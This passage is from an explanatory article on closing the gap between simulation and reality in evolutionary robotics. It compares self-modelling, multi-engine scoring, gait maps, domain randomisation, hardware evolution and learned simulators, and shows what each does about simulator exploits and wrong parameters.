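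Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared this with two versions that chose movements at random. They ran each of the three versions 30 times, with 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations. Choosing movements by disagreement found the correct body layout more often and produced more accurate models. Learning by trial and error on the robot alone would have taken hundreds or thousands of tests.

The researchers took the model from the most successful run, evolved 30 gaits with it and tried them all on the robot. The gaits clearly tended to move the robot forward, unlike 30 random movement patterns, but the distances it travelled differed from the predictions. They thought the most likely causes were friction and symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. The tilt readings give much less information about how a robot's feet slip than about how its body is put together.

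Self-modelling can correct the simulated body's dimensions and layout to account for damage and some manufacturing errors, but it doesn't fix faulty contact calculations. If the physics engine throws overlapping limbs apart, it will do so in the corrected model too, and evolution can still exploit the error.

### Scoring in several physics engines

Replaying a champion in a second engine can expose an exploit, but only after a whole run has gone into evolving it. Boeing instead used several engines during evolution, through software called the Physics Abstraction Layer. It gives the engines a common interface, so a robot described once can run in any of them.

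Boeing evolved controllers that moved a two-legged robot's joints along smooth curves. Controllers evolved with several physics engines outperformed those from earlier approaches. Boeing also evolved controllers that steered an underwater vehicle along a wall. Those evolved with a combination of different water models outperformed those evolved with a particle-based or grid-based model alone. In *Bridging the Reality Gap*, Eaton (2016) used two simulators to evolve whole-body movements for Nao, another humanoid robot.

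The rule for combining the scores can change which creature wins. Suppose one creature exploits a bug in one of four engines and travels 10 metres there, but only 1 metre in each of the others. Another creature walks 3 metres in each engine. The exploiter wins on the average score, with 3.25 metres to the walker's 3. If the program uses the lowest score instead, the walker wins by 3 metres to 1.

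If one engine handles thin legs badly, using the lowest score can eliminate every thin-legged walker, however well it does in the other engines. The median or second-lowest score is less strict.

This approach suits evolving bodies better than most other approaches do, because the software can build each new body in every engine automatically. Using four engines takes roughly four times the computing of using one, but requires no real-world trials. The method blocks exploits that depend on one engine's bugs, but not exploits that depend on errors all the engines share. For example, if they all use the Coulomb model of friction, none of them accounts for how much of a foot touches the floor. The method also doesn't help if the experimenter gives every engine the same wrong coefficient of friction.

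### Searching a map of gaits on the real robot

Cully's team prepared alternatives in case the best simulated gait failed. They built a map of gaits for a six-legged robot, including walking on its elbows, and sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground. For the version they published in 2015, they ran about 40 million simulated trials of an undamaged robot over two weeks and filled the map with around 13,000 gaits.

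After the robot is damaged, the program treats the speeds in the map as predictions. The robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, and the program uses the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits. This process repeats until a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.29 for the similar gait B and 0.25 for the very different gait C. On the damaged robot, A reaches only 0.05. The program lowers its prediction for B to 0.10 without trying it and tests C, which reaches 0.23. If the best remaining prediction is now 0.24, the program stops, because C's speed is more than 90 per cent of that (0.216).

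Cully and colleagues tested the robot with several kinds of damage, including missing legs, and it typically found a working gait in under two minutes without having to diagnose the damage. The same procedure can compensate for a simulator's errors, because an unexpectedly slippery floor, like a damaged leg, makes gaits perform differently than the simulation predicted.

An exploit in the map fails when the robot tries it, and the program then lowers its predictions for similar gaits. But exploits can do harm earlier, while the program is filling the map. Each place holds only the fastest gait of its kind, so a gait that gains speed from a contact error in the simulation can replace a slower one that would have worked on the real robot. If this happens throughout the map, the robot has no good alternatives left to try. The map also assumes a fixed body, since a robot can change its gait in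 seconds but can't change its number of legs.

### Randomising the simulation's parameters

Researchers who train robots by trial and error in simulation often use *domain randomisation*. For each trial, the program draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength and delay, in the hope that the real values lie within the ranges. Jakobi's small variations between trials were an early form of this. Jakobi also tried to make irrelevant features unusable, whereas domain randomisation mostly covers uncertainty about numbers the simulation needs.

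A controller that has to work across a range of friction may move more slowly than a particular floor allows. Suppose a robot weighs 19.6 newtons and moves faster the harder it pushes, but its feet slip if the push exceeds its weight times the coefficient of friction. The program draws the coefficient evenly from 0.4 to 1.0, and a robot that slips scores nothing. A controller that must never slip can push with at most 7.8 newtons, even though a floor with a coefficient of 0.8 would allow 15.7.

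Selecting on the average score favours a slightly riskier controller. If the score is proportional to the push, the best choice is 9.8 newtons, which works whenever the friction coefficient is at least 0.5. The robot then slips in one trial in six, but its average score is about 4 per cent higher than the safe controller's. The riskier controller fails on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.45, even though the simulation included floors like it. An experimenter who cares about slippery floors has to score the worst trials separately or simulate such floors more often.

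Randomisation works well for uncertain parameters, as long as the ranges include the real values. It blocks a simulator exploit only if varying one of those parameters disrupts the exploit. For example, changing a creature's mass by 10 per cent won't stop it from gaining energy through explicit Euler integration. Randomisation doesn't close fitness loopholes either, because a tower-like creature that scores by falling over will fall at any mass and with almost any friction.

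### Evolving on the machine itself

Evolution on a real robot involves no simulator to exploit and no reality gap, at least for the robot and floor used, but it is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment by Floreano and Mondada in which a Khepera robot took 65 hours to evolve obstacle avoidance, at 39 minutes for each of 100 generations. Researchers also have to supply power, return the robot to its starting place, measure its performance automatically and repair what breaks. Wear can change the robot during the run, so later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

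Building new bodies is a bigger obstacle. At 12 to 22 hours per body, one printer would need five to nine months to produce a single generation of 300 creatures. One four-legged robot avoids this with motorised legs whose lower segments change length, so evolution can adjust part of its body without anyone rebuilding it. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, researchers lowered the motors' voltage, which weakened the joints, and evolution adapted both the body and the gait. But this robot can only become taller or shorter, so evolution can't change how many legs it has.

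Starting in simulation and finishing on the robot is often a better use of time. Jakobi and colleagues describe earlier Khepera controllers that transferred badly from simulation but succeeded after a few more generations on the real robot. In another experiment, a method that produced unimpressive gaits when run directly on a four-legged robot produced very fast ones when run in simulation first. For a robot with only a few joints, moving most of the search into simulation cut the total time by a factor of at least 2.5 to 30, depending on how thorough the search was.

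A real machine can still exploit the fitness measure by falling over to gain distance or waving a limb in front of the camera that tracks it. It can also come to depend on one particular piece of hardware, as Thompson's circuit did.

### What each method blocks

None of these methods closes a fitness loophole, because none of them changes what the score rewards. They differ in how they deal with errors in the simulation:

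| Method | Trials on the real robot | Simulator exploits | Wrong parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic noise | Measurements beforehand | Blocks those that need exact repetition | Helps a little |
| Minimal simulation | Rough measurements beforehand | Blocks those that depend on a varied feature | Tolerates them within the varied range |
| Transferability | About 10 | Avoids those that resemble a failed trial | Avoids the gaits they affect most |
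| Self-modelling | 16 | Doesn't block them | Corrects the body's layout and dimensions |
| Several engines | None | Blocks those that fail in the other engines | Doesn't help if the engines share them |
| Map of gaits | A few per adaptation | Rejects them on the robot, but they may have displaced good gaits | Finds a gait that works anyway |
| Randomised parameters | None | Blocks few | Tolerates them within the chosen ranges |
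| Evolution on hardware | All of them | Removes them | Removes them |

Researchers who evolve bodies as well as controllers can combine several of these methods without building many robots. Scoring creatures in two physics engines and varying the parameters between trials requires no real robots, and a transferability model can then guide the choice of the few bodies worth building. The fitness measure has to be sound first, because several of these methods favour any behaviour that stays the same across conditions, including falling over.

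### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent robots that transferred well, such as Yu and colleagues' modular walkers, relied mainly on randomisation and more accurate motor models. *Booster Lab* uses a second physics engine to check finished controllers, whereas Boeing used one to select among controllers as they evolved.

The 2025 survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* covers domain randomisation, using real recordings to improve the simulation, and training on a mixture of real and simulated data. Improving the simulation from recordings continues the idea behind self-modelling, but with much more data and usually with a robot whose body is already known.

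Some researchers now replace all or part of the physics engine with a neural network trained on recordings of a real robot. The network can capture effects that the engine's equations omit, such as a worn gearbox. It has no contact solver whose bugs a creature could exploit, but it can be badly wrong about movements that the recordings don't contain. The recordings in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, for example, contained no falls.

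Evolution makes this problem worse because it favours movements whose outcomes the network overestimates, and large overestimates are most likely for unfamiliar movements. New bodies are harder still, because a network trained on one four-legged robot has no data on a six-legged creature.

One precaution is to train several networks on the same recordings and compare their predictions. If five networks predict that a gait will travel 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0 metres, the recordings probably cover it. If they predict 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 7.5 metres, the average is higher, at 3 metres, but unreliable. The program that evolves the creatures should penalise such disagreement during selection, either by subtracting a penalty from the fitness or by using the lowest prediction. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson had their robot seek out the movements on which its models disagreed, because those gave it the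 most information. Researchers should likewise try some of the penalised gaits on the real robot to collect the missing data.
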